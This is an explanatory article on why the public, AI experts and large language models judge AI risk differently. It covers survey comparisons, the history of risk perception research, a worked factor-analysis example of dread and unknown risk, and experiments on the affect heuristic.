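# Why the public, experts and AI systems judge the risks of AI differently

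## What is being compared: risk judgments of the public, experts and AI systems

Risk perception research examines how people judge dangers and why different groups judge the same danger differently. The field developed around nuclear power and other industrial hazards. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject, and an unusual one because AI systems can answer the survey questions themselves. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 large language models, which are AI systems that answer in text, the same question word for word and got a median of 10%. Among the US public, the research group Rethink Priorities found a median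 of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100.

These figures don't support ranking the groups by how high they put the risk. The public's question covered only extinction and set a deadline, while the researchers' question also covered disempowerment and set no deadline. The public's most common answer was about 1%, far below its median. The researchers and the models were asked the same question, but which group's estimate is higher depends on the average used. The models had the higher median, but a minority of researchers gave very high numbers, which raised the researchers' mean to 16.2%, compared with 10.2% for the models.

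Anyone comparing risk judgments has to separate real differences in judgment from differences in the question, the sample or the timing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, in a survey taken before a public event at Harvard University, the median audience member chose the answer band from 40% to 60%. That is roughly ten times the researchers' median on nearly the same question. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. The organisers had also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, and they offered answer bands, whereas the researchers typed in a number. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and the two medians alone don't show how much of it reflects a real difference of opinion.

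### Four things called "risk"

Some disagreements about risk arise because people mean different things by the word. In toxicology and epidemiology, a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its effects. In *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) compare this technical meaning with a broader one from research on how non-specialists judge hazards, in which personal values and social circumstances also affect the judgment. Surveys about AI use both meanings, often without indicating which, and use "risk" for at least four different quantities.

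A question about probability must define an event and give a date to be usable, but many published figures lack one or the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, points out that experts often give no time frame for their estimates and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe.

Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened. The wording of the 2023 question mostly fixes severity, but a respondent who thinks people could live tolerably under permanent AI rule has a milder event in mind than one who pictures extinction. For lesser harms, researchers have to ask about severity separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on probability, severity and overall concern.

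Multiplying probability by severity can give the same number for dangers that hardly anyone regards as the same, such as a 1% chance of a million deaths and the certainty of ten thousand. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) warn in *High impact low probability events*, a review of rare disasters, that this calculation can put a rare catastrophe in the same class as frequent small accidents. People also differ in which of the two factors they attend to. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, described disputes over where to build terminals for liquefied natural gas. Some assessments treated a site as acceptable because the chance of a catastrophic accident fell below a critical level, while others started from the worst case and gave little weight to how likely it was. A survey that asks only "how risky is AI?" will therefore get answers based on probability from some respondents and on severity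 from others.

Worry is a feeling and need not follow probability, so nobody should infer a probability from a worry score. Parents can be very worried about abduction while knowing that it is rare. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of US adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but that figure doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probability of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median member of the public gave it 35% and the median expert 62%. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave 70%. The events and samples differ between the two surveys, so they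 can't show that the same people are both worried about a disaster and doubtful that it will happen.

Acceptability is whether a risk is worth putting up with, given the benefits, the alternatives and who would bear the harm. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe by 2030. One used to certify aircraft, holds AI to the same standard, and wants development to stop until the probability falls. The other has a sick child, thinks AI will find the drug in time, and would take the chance. They would give the same answer to a survey question about the probability of catastrophe, but opposite answers to one about whether to halt development. More facts about AI may not resolve their disagreement, because they don't disagree about any fact in the example.

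Clahsen and colleagues describe the two kinds of dispute with terms from the sociologist Ortwin Renn. Interpretative ambiguity means that people read the same evidence differently, and normative ambiguity means that they disagree about what is acceptable. Experts mix the two as easily as anyone. In the Delphi study, the experts gave most of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI development continued as usual. Neil Thompson, the director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said in a University of Queensland (2026) news release that in nuclear power or aviation "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable". Someone could accept the experts' probability estimates but reject Thompson's judgment of acceptability, which borrows its standard from other industries.

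### Who the three groups are

The lay public means people with no professional expertise in AI. Researchers usually study them through a representative sample, which matches the adult population on traits such as age, sex and education. The audience at Harvard may have been mostly lay people, but it was not a representative sample, so its median applies only to the people in that room.

"Expert" is a looser term. An expert here is someone whom a study has chosen for professional knowledge of AI or its risks, and studies choose differently. The 2023 survey went to AI researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, recruited 339 people from industry, academia and policy, so a specialist in regulation who has never trained a model can count as an expert. Neither choice is wrong, because a researcher who improves image recognition knows how models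 work but may never have thought hard about losing control of them, while the regulation specialist may have thought hard about that without knowing how models work. A reader therefore can't treat the two studies' medians as the opinion of the same kind of expert at two dates. Superforecasters are skilled at predicting, but many of them know no more about AI than an interested amateur. Most studies report them as a separate group.

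The third group consists of large language models. A model's risk judgment is text that it generates in response to a prompt, based on further training by its developer to answer in a certain manner and on patterns it first learned from a vast amount of human writing. That writing probably includes published expert surveys. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters, so when models and researchers give similar figures, the models may be repeating the researchers' figures.

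Models' risk estimates also depend on the prompt, including details that are irrelevant to the answer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), six models estimated the odds that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years. One version of the prompt asked only for the estimate, while another first mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company, hoping it would be the first to reach human-level AI. The odds of a crash do not depend on who is asking, so any systematic difference between the versions must come from something other than evidence about the market. The paper attributes such differences to the models' own values, which influence the answers without this being visible in the text.

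It is an open question whether such an answer reflects anything like a belief. Kauk cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs", but there is some evidence that models can predict which questions they will get right and can describe tendencies they picked up in training, which merely repeating other people's opinions would not explain. A comparison doesn't need to settle this, as long as it reports the answer as the output of a named model to a given prompt on a given date. It also has to separate the answers a model gives as itself from those of simulated respondents, where the model is told to reply as, say, a retired teacher from Ohio, because the simulated answers are guesses about what people think.

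### From accident records to questionnaires

Comparisons between experts and the public began with a dispute over nuclear power. In the 1960s nuclear engineers assured the public that reactors were safe, but much of the public did not want them, and the engineers tended to blame ignorance. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to determine how safe is safe enough without asking people for their opinions. He used revealed preference, a method in which the analyst infers what people accept from what they already do.

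For each activity, such as driving, flying or mining, Starr took a death rate from accident statistics and estimated the benefit in money. Starr then plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for risks that people choose and risks that others impose on them, and took the resulting pattern to show which risks society accepts. Accepted risk appeared to rise with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with eight times the risk. The public also seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

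These results became famous, but they were fragile. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated the analysis on Starr's own data and found a best-fitting power of 1.8 instead of 3 for voluntary activities. The involuntary curve had only four points, and the position of one of them (natural hazards) was arbitrary because it had no benefit figure. Without that point, the fitted power rose to about six. The two refitted curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk. The benefit figures also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. Their more basic objection was that people act on the risks they perceive, with whatever information they have at the time, and accident statistics measure neither the perceptions nor the information.

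Another way to learn what risks people accept is to ask them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, including newness, dread and whether people take the risk by choice. They thought most current risks were unacceptably high, which contradicts Starr's premise that society already accepts the risks it lives with, and so that existing death rates show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. But the levels of risk they called acceptable did rise with benefit, as Starr had argued. A sample of 76 people from one organisation is weak evidence about the public at large, but the method, known as the psychometric paradigm,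 lasted, and most work on public judgments of AI descends from it.

### The missing accident record

Starr assumed that accident records were adequate to reveal consistent patterns. There are no such records for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. McMillan and colleagues note that past frequency is often an unreliable guide to probability even for rare disasters that have happened before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that no one has access to an "objective" probability of doom from AI.

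When people are asked in a survey how many die each year in car crashes, each group's answers can be compared with the recorded number. There is no such number for AI catastrophe, so a perception gap there is only the difference between one group's estimates and another's. Calling the public's 15% an overestimate because researchers said 5% assumes that the researchers are right, which nobody can check.

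Waiting won't do much to show which estimates are right either. The 2023 question has no deadline, so "it didn't happen" will never become the correct answer. Even if the deadline were 2100 and humans were still in charge then, the result would barely distinguish a person who had said 5% from one who had said 10%. The first gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence would favour the first by only 95 to 90. Forecasters normally deal with this problem by scoring many predictions together, since about one in ten of the events to which they give 10% should happen. They can't do that for human extinction, which is a single event and would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

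The best available substitute for scoring long-range forecasts is to score the same people on nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in a 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well. This result gives no reason to prefer one group's long-range estimates to the other's. Even if one group had clearly done better, its skill at three-year questions might not carry over to forecasts for the end of the century.

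Without established correct answers to check the groups' judgments against, the order of the work matters. Analysts first need to choose which of the four quantities to measure and write a question that a pensioner, a researcher and a language model can all answer. They can then compare the groups, keeping wording, samples and dates as similar as the budget allows. Any gap that remains needs explaining, because disputes over evidence and disputes over values call for different responses. The last steps are deciding what governments should do about the gap and how to talk about AI risk with people on either side of it, since both depend on that explanation.

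## Measuring dread and unknown risk with factor analysis

Researchers using the psychometric paradigm study what kind of risk something is, as well as how large it is. People rate many hazards on scales such as how new each hazard is and how much they dread it. Researchers then run a factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlated scales to a few underlying dimensions. Studies since the 1970s have repeatedly found two dimensions, called dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk when people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. It scores high on unknown risk when they see it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science.

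Measuring dread and unknown risk separately could help explain a gap in how people perceive AI. Two groups might give AI the same overall risk score, one because it pictures a catastrophe and the other because nobody seems to understand the technology. A single question about risk wouldn't show this difference. But no published study appears to place AI on both dimensions, so for now the classic studies are mostly useful as a model for a survey that would.

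### From questionnaire to table

Researchers first choose a list of hazards. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used 30, ranging from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The list has to be long and varied because the analysis looks for patterns across hazards. If a thousand people rate only AI, a researcher can still correlate their answers, but the factors will describe how people differ from one another, not how AI differs from other hazards such as pesticides.

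Next come the scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with US adults whom they recruited online in 2013, and kept its nine seven-point scales. In order, these ask:

1. whether people take on the risk voluntarily
2. whether death or injury comes at once or later
3. how precisely the people exposed know the risk
4. how precisely science knows it
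5. whether personal skill or diligence can prevent death or serious injury
6. whether the risk is new or old
7. whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
8. whether people can think about it calmly or feel great dread
9. how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Observability and fairness, which appear in the usual definitions of the two factors, came in with later studies.

Participants rated all 30 hazards on one scale before moving on to the next, and with nine scales each person gave 270 ratings. They also did separate tasks about risk or benefit and about acceptability, and the whole session took about 90 minutes on average. Fox-Glassman and Weber dropped eight people who had clearly not read the instructions, which left 75 participants. They then averaged the ratings across participants to get a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale. Here are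 five of the 30 rows and four of the nine columns.

| Hazard | Dreaded | Catastrophic | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 4.27 | 2.47 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.53 | 2.10 |
| Vaccinations | 2.57 | 2.56 | 3.66 | 2.68 |
| Food colouring | 2.06 | 2.56 | 3.93 | 3.23 |
| Bicycles | 1.61 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 2.29 |

The "new" column shows 8 minus the published average, because on the questionnaire 1 meant new and 7 meant old. Forgetting to reverse a scale only flips the sign of its loading, but that makes the result easy to misread.

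### A worked example with four scales

The next step is to correlate every scale with every other scale across the hazards. Suppose the four scales in the table gave these correlations:

| | Dreaded | Catastrophic | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unknown to science | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

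These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short, but they are plausible, since the correlations within the two pairs were 0.68 and 0.67 in the 2013 data. A correlation of 0.8 means that hazards with above-average dread are usually above average on catastrophe too. With a correlation of 0.1, knowing how much people dread a hazard hardly helps in guessing how new it seems to them.

The classic studies extract factors by principal components analysis, which first finds the weighted combination of scales that varies most from hazard to hazard. It then finds the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many combinations as scales. The variance of each combination is its eigenvalue. Each standardised scale has a variance of 1, so the four eigenvalues add up to 4.

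This matrix is simple enough to solve by hand. The two smallest eigenvalues belong to the differences within each pair. Scores for "dreaded" and "catastrophic" rarely lie far apart, so their difference has an eigenvalue of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. The difference between "new" and "unknown to science" has 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. This leaves 3.40 for the sums of the pairs. If the pairs had nothing to do with each other, the sums would have eigenvalues of 1.80 and 1.60. The small correlations between the pairs push these values apart, to 1.70 ± √(0.1² + 0.2²), which gives 1.92 and 1.48. (The 0.1 under the root is half the gap between 1.80 and 1.60, and the 0.2 comes from the four correlations of 0.1 between the pairs.)

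The first factor accounts for 1.92 of the 4 units of variance (48%) and the second for 1.48 (37%), which makes 85% together. A common rule is to keep only factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor below 1 accounts for less variance than a single scale does. Only the first two factors meet this rule, since the other two have eigenvalues of 0.40 and 0.20.

A loading is the correlation between a scale and a factor, when the factors are uncorrelated. The loadings that come straight out of the extraction, in the first two columns below, are hard to interpret:

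| Scale | First factor | Second factor | First, after rotation | Second, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | 0.83 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Catastrophic | 0.83 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| New | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Unknown to science | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

Before rotation, every scale loads on the first factor, which looks like a general measure of badness, and the second factor contrasts the two pairs. Rotation turns the axes without moving the points. Varimax, the usual method, keeps the axes at right angles and turns them to the position where each scale comes closest to loading on only one factor, which is a turn of about 32 degrees in this example. The dread scale's loading of 0.95 means that the first factor accounts for 0.95², or 90%, of its variance, and the newness scale's loading of 0.89 means that the second factor accounts for about 80% of its variance.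 The cross-loadings are about 0.05 rather than zero because the pairs correlate slightly. Together, the two factors still account for 85% of the total variance after rotation, now split as 45% and 40%.

A researcher names the factors by looking at which scales load on them. The first is called dread because "dreaded" and "catastrophic" load on it. Finally, the researcher scores each hazard on both factors and plots it. A hazard that is two standard deviations above average on "dreaded" and "catastrophic", and average on the other two scales, scores about 2.1 on dread and −0.1 on unknown.

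The 85% also depends on the extraction method. Principal components analysis analyzes all the variance in the scales, including variance that is unique to one scale or is noise. Principal axis factoring, a common alternative, analyzes only the variance that the scales share. On the same matrix, two factors would account for 70% with this method. So a study that reports 85% has not necessarily found a clearer pattern than one that reports 70%.

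### What the 1978 factors looked like

The textbook description of the two factors is tidier than the first results. These are the loadings from 1978 and from the 2013 replication, with the high end of each scale as its name:

| Scale | 1978, factor 1 | 1978, factor 2 | 2013, factor 1 | 2013, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
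| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In the 1978 study, the dread scale loaded slightly more on the first factor, later called "unknown risk", than on the second. Fischhoff and colleagues called the factors "technological risk" and "severity", which fit these loadings better than the later names do. The later names fit poorly partly because the study did not rotate the factors. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees changes the dread scale's loadings to about 0.42 and 0.79, and those of "unknown to science" to about 0.92 and 0.04, which is much closer to the later division between unknown risk and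 dread.

The 2013 factors looked similar to those from 1978 without any rotation. They explained 47% and 37% of the variance, compared with 59% and 21% in 1978, and a third factor would have added only 6%. The order of the hazards by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years (the rank correlation was 0.83). But nuclear power, once an outlier on both factors, had fallen to tenth of 30 on unknown risk while staying high on dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such shifts as rough impressions, since neither study had enough participants to compare the two maps statistically.

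Other lists of hazards and scales can produce more than two factors. In a mid-1990s study of ecological risk, McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 items on 30 scales and found five factors. Clahsen and colleagues note that research on hazards to people has repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed. New scales written for AI are therefore likely to change the number of factors.

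The two-factor map became famous through Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which plotted 81 hazards on it. In Slovic's account, dread mattered more than unknown risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic also argued that an accident can do damage far beyond its victims if people take it as a warning about a technology they don't understand. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody at the time, but it set the nuclear industry back for years.

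The 2013 results complicate the part about unknown risk. The two factors together predicted 60% of the variance in perceived risk, but while a one-unit rise in dread went with a 4.4-point rise in perceived risk, a one-unit rise in unknown risk went with a 4.5-point fall. Participants gave high risk scores to hazards that science and the people exposed know well, such as handguns and smoking. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the nine scales separately, newer hazards came out as riskier, but so did more controllable ones, which the theory would not suggest. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, coefficients like these can easily change sign, so it would be unwise to rely much on any one of them.

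### Nuclear power, lay people and experts

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by the same research group, compared three lay groups with experts. Each person gave the least risky of the 30 items a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League of Women Voters members and the students ranked nuclear power first, members of a community service club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. But the experts saw more risk than the lay groups did in surgery, swimming, X-rays and non-nuclear electric power.

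For 25 of the 30 items, the researchers could find technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately.

Other results in the same study don't fit the explanation that the experts knew the facts and the public didn't. All four groups gave similar average ratings on the nine characteristics, and nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every one. The groups disagreed about how much of this counts as risk. Dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

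They probably disagreed about facts as well. More than a quarter of respondents gave answers that implied nuclear power would cause at least 100,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the next year.

The finding about experts also calls for caution, because only 15 took part and they worked on risk in general rather than specializing in each of the 30 hazards. The original instructions, which Fox-Glassman and Weber followed closely, told participants to consider the risk of dying. An expert who took this literally would have judged the hazards roughly by their death tolls. The result may therefore reflect how the experts read the question as much as how they think about risk.

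A study comparing how groups judge AI should therefore ask each group to rate both AI's features and its overall risk. With only the overall risk ratings, a researcher could not tell whether experts and the public see AI differently or see the same features but weigh them differently.

### Where AI would fall

Several studies come close to placing AI on the map of dread and unknown risk but do not do so. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, adapted the psychometric paradigm for a survey of 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland in March 2025. Participants rated 17 tasks, from composing a song to delivering a court judgment, on how objective each task was, how far AI rather than a human should do it, and how high the risk would be if errors occurred. None of these questions covered dread, newness, control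 or scientific knowledge. The risk question is closer to severity than to probability, since it asks people to suppose that an error has occurred.

Michel and Siegrist do report two factors for the tasks, but they come from a different kind of table, with a row for each of the 923 people, a column for each task, and entries showing how much AI involvement each person wanted. One factor covered composing songs and writing novels, and the other covered nearly everything else. These factors group tasks that the same people want to hand over to AI, and don't measure dread or unknown risk.

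Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, treated how consequential a task is as a parallel to dread. The two overlap, but a person can calmly judge that a surgical error would be very serious, whereas the dread scale measures a gut reaction. They also describe unknown risk as an assessment of probabilities. This reading is more doubtful, because the odds of a coin toss are known even though its outcome is uncertain. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, drew on what they call the risk perception paradigm for a survey of 2,000 people in July 2019. They measured perceived risk, benefit, trust, knowledge and image, but again not dread or unknown risk. Philipp Brauner and colleagues measured risk and benefit rather than dread in their work on public views of AI.

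Without ratings, we can only guess where AI would fall on each scale. It would plausibly score high on newness and on being unknown to science, since even its developers can't fully explain how large models produce their answers. It might also score as uncontrollable, because personal skill can't protect anyone from a system that escapes human control. Voluntariness is harder to guess, because people can choose whether to use a chatbot but not whether their bank uses AI to judge their creditworthiness. Fatality is also hard to guess, because a wrong answer from a chatbot rarely kills anyone, while a loss of control over AI might kill everyone. Dread is difficult to infer from the Quinnipiac poll, in which 73% of US adults said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. People can be concerned about that scenario without feeling gut-level dread of the technology, and some of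 those respondents may use AI every day without feeling any.

All of this is conjecture, because it relies on one person's intuition instead of the ratings that the method is meant to collect. Researchers could have language models fill in the scales, but that wouldn't show how people rate AI. A hazard's position also depends on the other hazards in the list, and the classic list contains nothing like AI. In 2013 the averages for "unknown to science" ran only from 1.86 for smoking to 3.23 for food colouring, on a scale that goes up to 7. AI might well fall far outside that range, where the existing results are no guide. Under the 2013 coefficients, the effects of dread and unknown risk nearly cancel, so a hazard equally high on both would have about average perceived risk, which seems unlikely for AI.

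The scales would also need to change. Four of the nine are about death or injury, which makes little sense for harms such as job losses or false information. Rewording them for AI would help, but AI's scores could then be compared with those of nuclear power or pesticides only if people rated those hazards again on the new scales.

### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that averaging makes the method look more powerful than it is. The factors in the 2013 study explained 84% of the variance in the nine scales and predicted 60% of the variance in perceived risk, but both figures are for ratings averaged over dozens of people. When Sjöberg used ratings of this kind to predict individuals' risk judgments, they explained closer to 20% of the variance.

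Averaging people's ratings can strengthen the correlation between two scales even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that the differences between hazards have a variance of 1 on each scale and correlate at 0.9 across the two scales. Individual disagreement adds a variance of 2 on each scale, and a person's disagreement on one scale is unrelated to their disagreement on the other. Individual ratings then correlate at 0.9 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.30, so one scale accounts for 9% of the variance in the other. Averaging over 75 people reduces the variance from disagreement from 2 to about 0.03, which raises the correlation to 0.88 and the explained share to 77%.

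Defenders of the method can reply that averaging across people helps explain why the public thinks nuclear power is riskier than X-rays, because it removes noise that would obscure the difference between hazards. They can accept that averages can't explain why one person fears AI more than their neighbour does. The reply seems right, but it limits what anyone may conclude from the averages. If AI turned out to be high on dread, that alone would not show that the people who dread it most are the ones who want it regulated.

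Sjöberg also thought the standard scales left out something important, the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. Factor analysis can only identify dimensions that the survey questions cover, so it would have missed this one.

In 2005, Michael Siegrist, Carmen Keller and Henk Kiers used a three-way analysis, which keeps people as a third dimension of the table instead of averaging their answers. They argued that people differ in ways the standard map does not show. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found limited agreement among participants in the 2013 data. On a coefficient from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, eight of the nine scales scored between 0.24 and 0.42. In Castelo and Ward's survey of 400 people, women rated the risks of AI 7 to 11 points higher than men did on a 100-point scale. An average can also differ from every individual answer. If half the participants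 give AI a 1 for voluntariness because they are thinking of chatbots, and half give it a 7 because they are thinking of automated credit checks, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had been undecided. Researchers should therefore look at the spread of answers before plotting the mean.

Another problem with that example is that "AI" covers many hazards. In the Swiss survey, the average risk rating in case of errors ranged from 25 out of 100 for composing a song to 72 for making a medical diagnosis. Michel and Siegrist acknowledge that they treated AI as a single thing, and defend this by saying that consumers do the same in everyday speech. Their defense has some support, since polls and politicians also talk about "AI" without further detail. But people may not judge AI in general the way they judge its applications taken together. Castelo and Ward found that social conservatives saw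 more risk than others in AI diagnosis and driverless cars, while for AI in general the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The practical solution is to give "AI" its own row in the table and add separate rows for, say, a chatbot that answers health questions, a program that selects job candidates, an autonomous weapon and a system that evades human control.

### The order of the questions

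Ratings also depend on the order of the questions. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, tested this on 1,352 US adults. Each person rated one of four hazards (tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or poor air quality) on five-point scales, in one of 16 question orders. The general question, "How risky is [hazard]?", averaged 4.08 when it came before the specific questions and 3.74 when it came after them. Answers to the specific questions hardly changed when the general question came first. Ratings of severity and worry were also lower after questions about probability (2.98 instead of 3.29), but ratings of probability were not lower after questions about severity and worry. People with a more analytical thinking style shifted more on the general question.

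Meier and Song recommend asking the general question first, and asking about consequences before probability. The 1978 and 2013 studies asked about overall risk before the nine scales, which is consistent with the first recommendation. Fox-Glassman and Weber also varied the order of the hazards and found no effect, although 75 people are too few to rule out a small one.

The order of the nine scales might also have affected the results. In Meier and Song's data, later answers shifted towards earlier ones, and the correlation between the two usually became stronger. Factor analysis is based on such correlations. The 2013 study kept closely to the 1978 order, which ended with the scales for catastrophe, dread and fatality, the ones that define the dread factor. Placing them together might have strengthened the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. Control came earlier and still loaded −0.88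 on dread in 2013, while newness came between control and catastrophe and loaded mainly on the other factor. A survey on AI can easily address this by randomising the order of the scales and running the factor analysis separately for people who got the dread questions early and people who got them late.

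## Testing whether feelings about AI drive judgments of its risks and benefits

The dread scale measures one strong feeling. A milder, more general feeling that something is good or bad, which psychologists call affect, may also influence how people judge risk. Paul Slovic and several colleagues proposed that people use affect as a shortcut, known as the affect heuristic. Someone rating the risk of nuclear power could think about accident rates and waste storage, but it is quicker to rely on an overall feeling about nuclear power. A bad feeling then leads to a high rating for risk and a low rating for benefit.

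The affect heuristic predicts that judged risk and judged benefit will move in opposite directions, even where the real risk and benefit don't. The heuristic would also suggest that experts may rate AI as safer than the public does partly because they like it more. If so, a survey question about AI's risks partly measures how much people like AI.

### Why the inverse relationship is puzzling

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, give a reason to expect a positive correlation between the real risks and benefits of the activities a society allows. Societies tolerate some dangerous activities because they are very useful, but tend to ban those that are dangerous and nearly useless. Yet people's ratings of risk and benefit are negatively correlated. They tend to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in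 benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse.

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic linked this pattern to liking. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. The affect heuristic could explain this, but so could a calculation that doesn't involve feelings. Someone rating the risk of X-rays might subtract the benefits from the risks and report the net risk, which would be low because X-rays are so useful. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which explanation was right.

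### Judging under time pressure

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides, air travel and roller blades. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The others had no time limit. Consulting a feeling is much faster than weighing pros and cons, so the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit should have been stronger under time pressure.

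The negative correlation between a student's own risk and benefit ratings was slightly stronger under time pressure, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.33 without it. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even in a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than the common two-tailed test. When correlations were calculated across students for each item, 19 of the 23 were more negative under time pressure. The correlation for alcoholic drinks was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. But with fewer than 30 students in each condition, any one of these item correlations could be far off.

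Time pressure also sped students up less than the study's design suggests. Students under pressure took about 4.4 seconds per item, and the others took about 5.5. One extra second is probably too short for much weighing of pros and cons, so both groups may have relied mostly on quick impressions.

### Information about only one side

The second experiment provides better evidence because it changed what people knew and compared their ratings before and after. Finucane and colleagues asked just over 200 University of Oregon students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a paragraph about each technology, covering either its risk or its benefit but not both, and rated all three again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to read that the risk of all three technologies was high, that it was low,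 that their benefit was high or that it was low.

After reading a paragraph that said nuclear power was low in risk, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not mention benefits. In 10 of the 12 combinations of technology and paragraph, the average rating for whichever the students had not read about, risk or benefit, moved as the affect heuristic predicts. Across all 12, changes in the risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.75.

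That figure describes averages, and individual students' ratings followed the pattern much less consistently. The paragraph moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in about 23% of all trials.

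Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half of them in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance and used the original paragraphs. The correlation across the 12 combinations came out at −0.87 in the US sample and −0.84 in the British one. The average changes, in points on the ten-point scale, are more informative:

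| Information given | Rating of the other side | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
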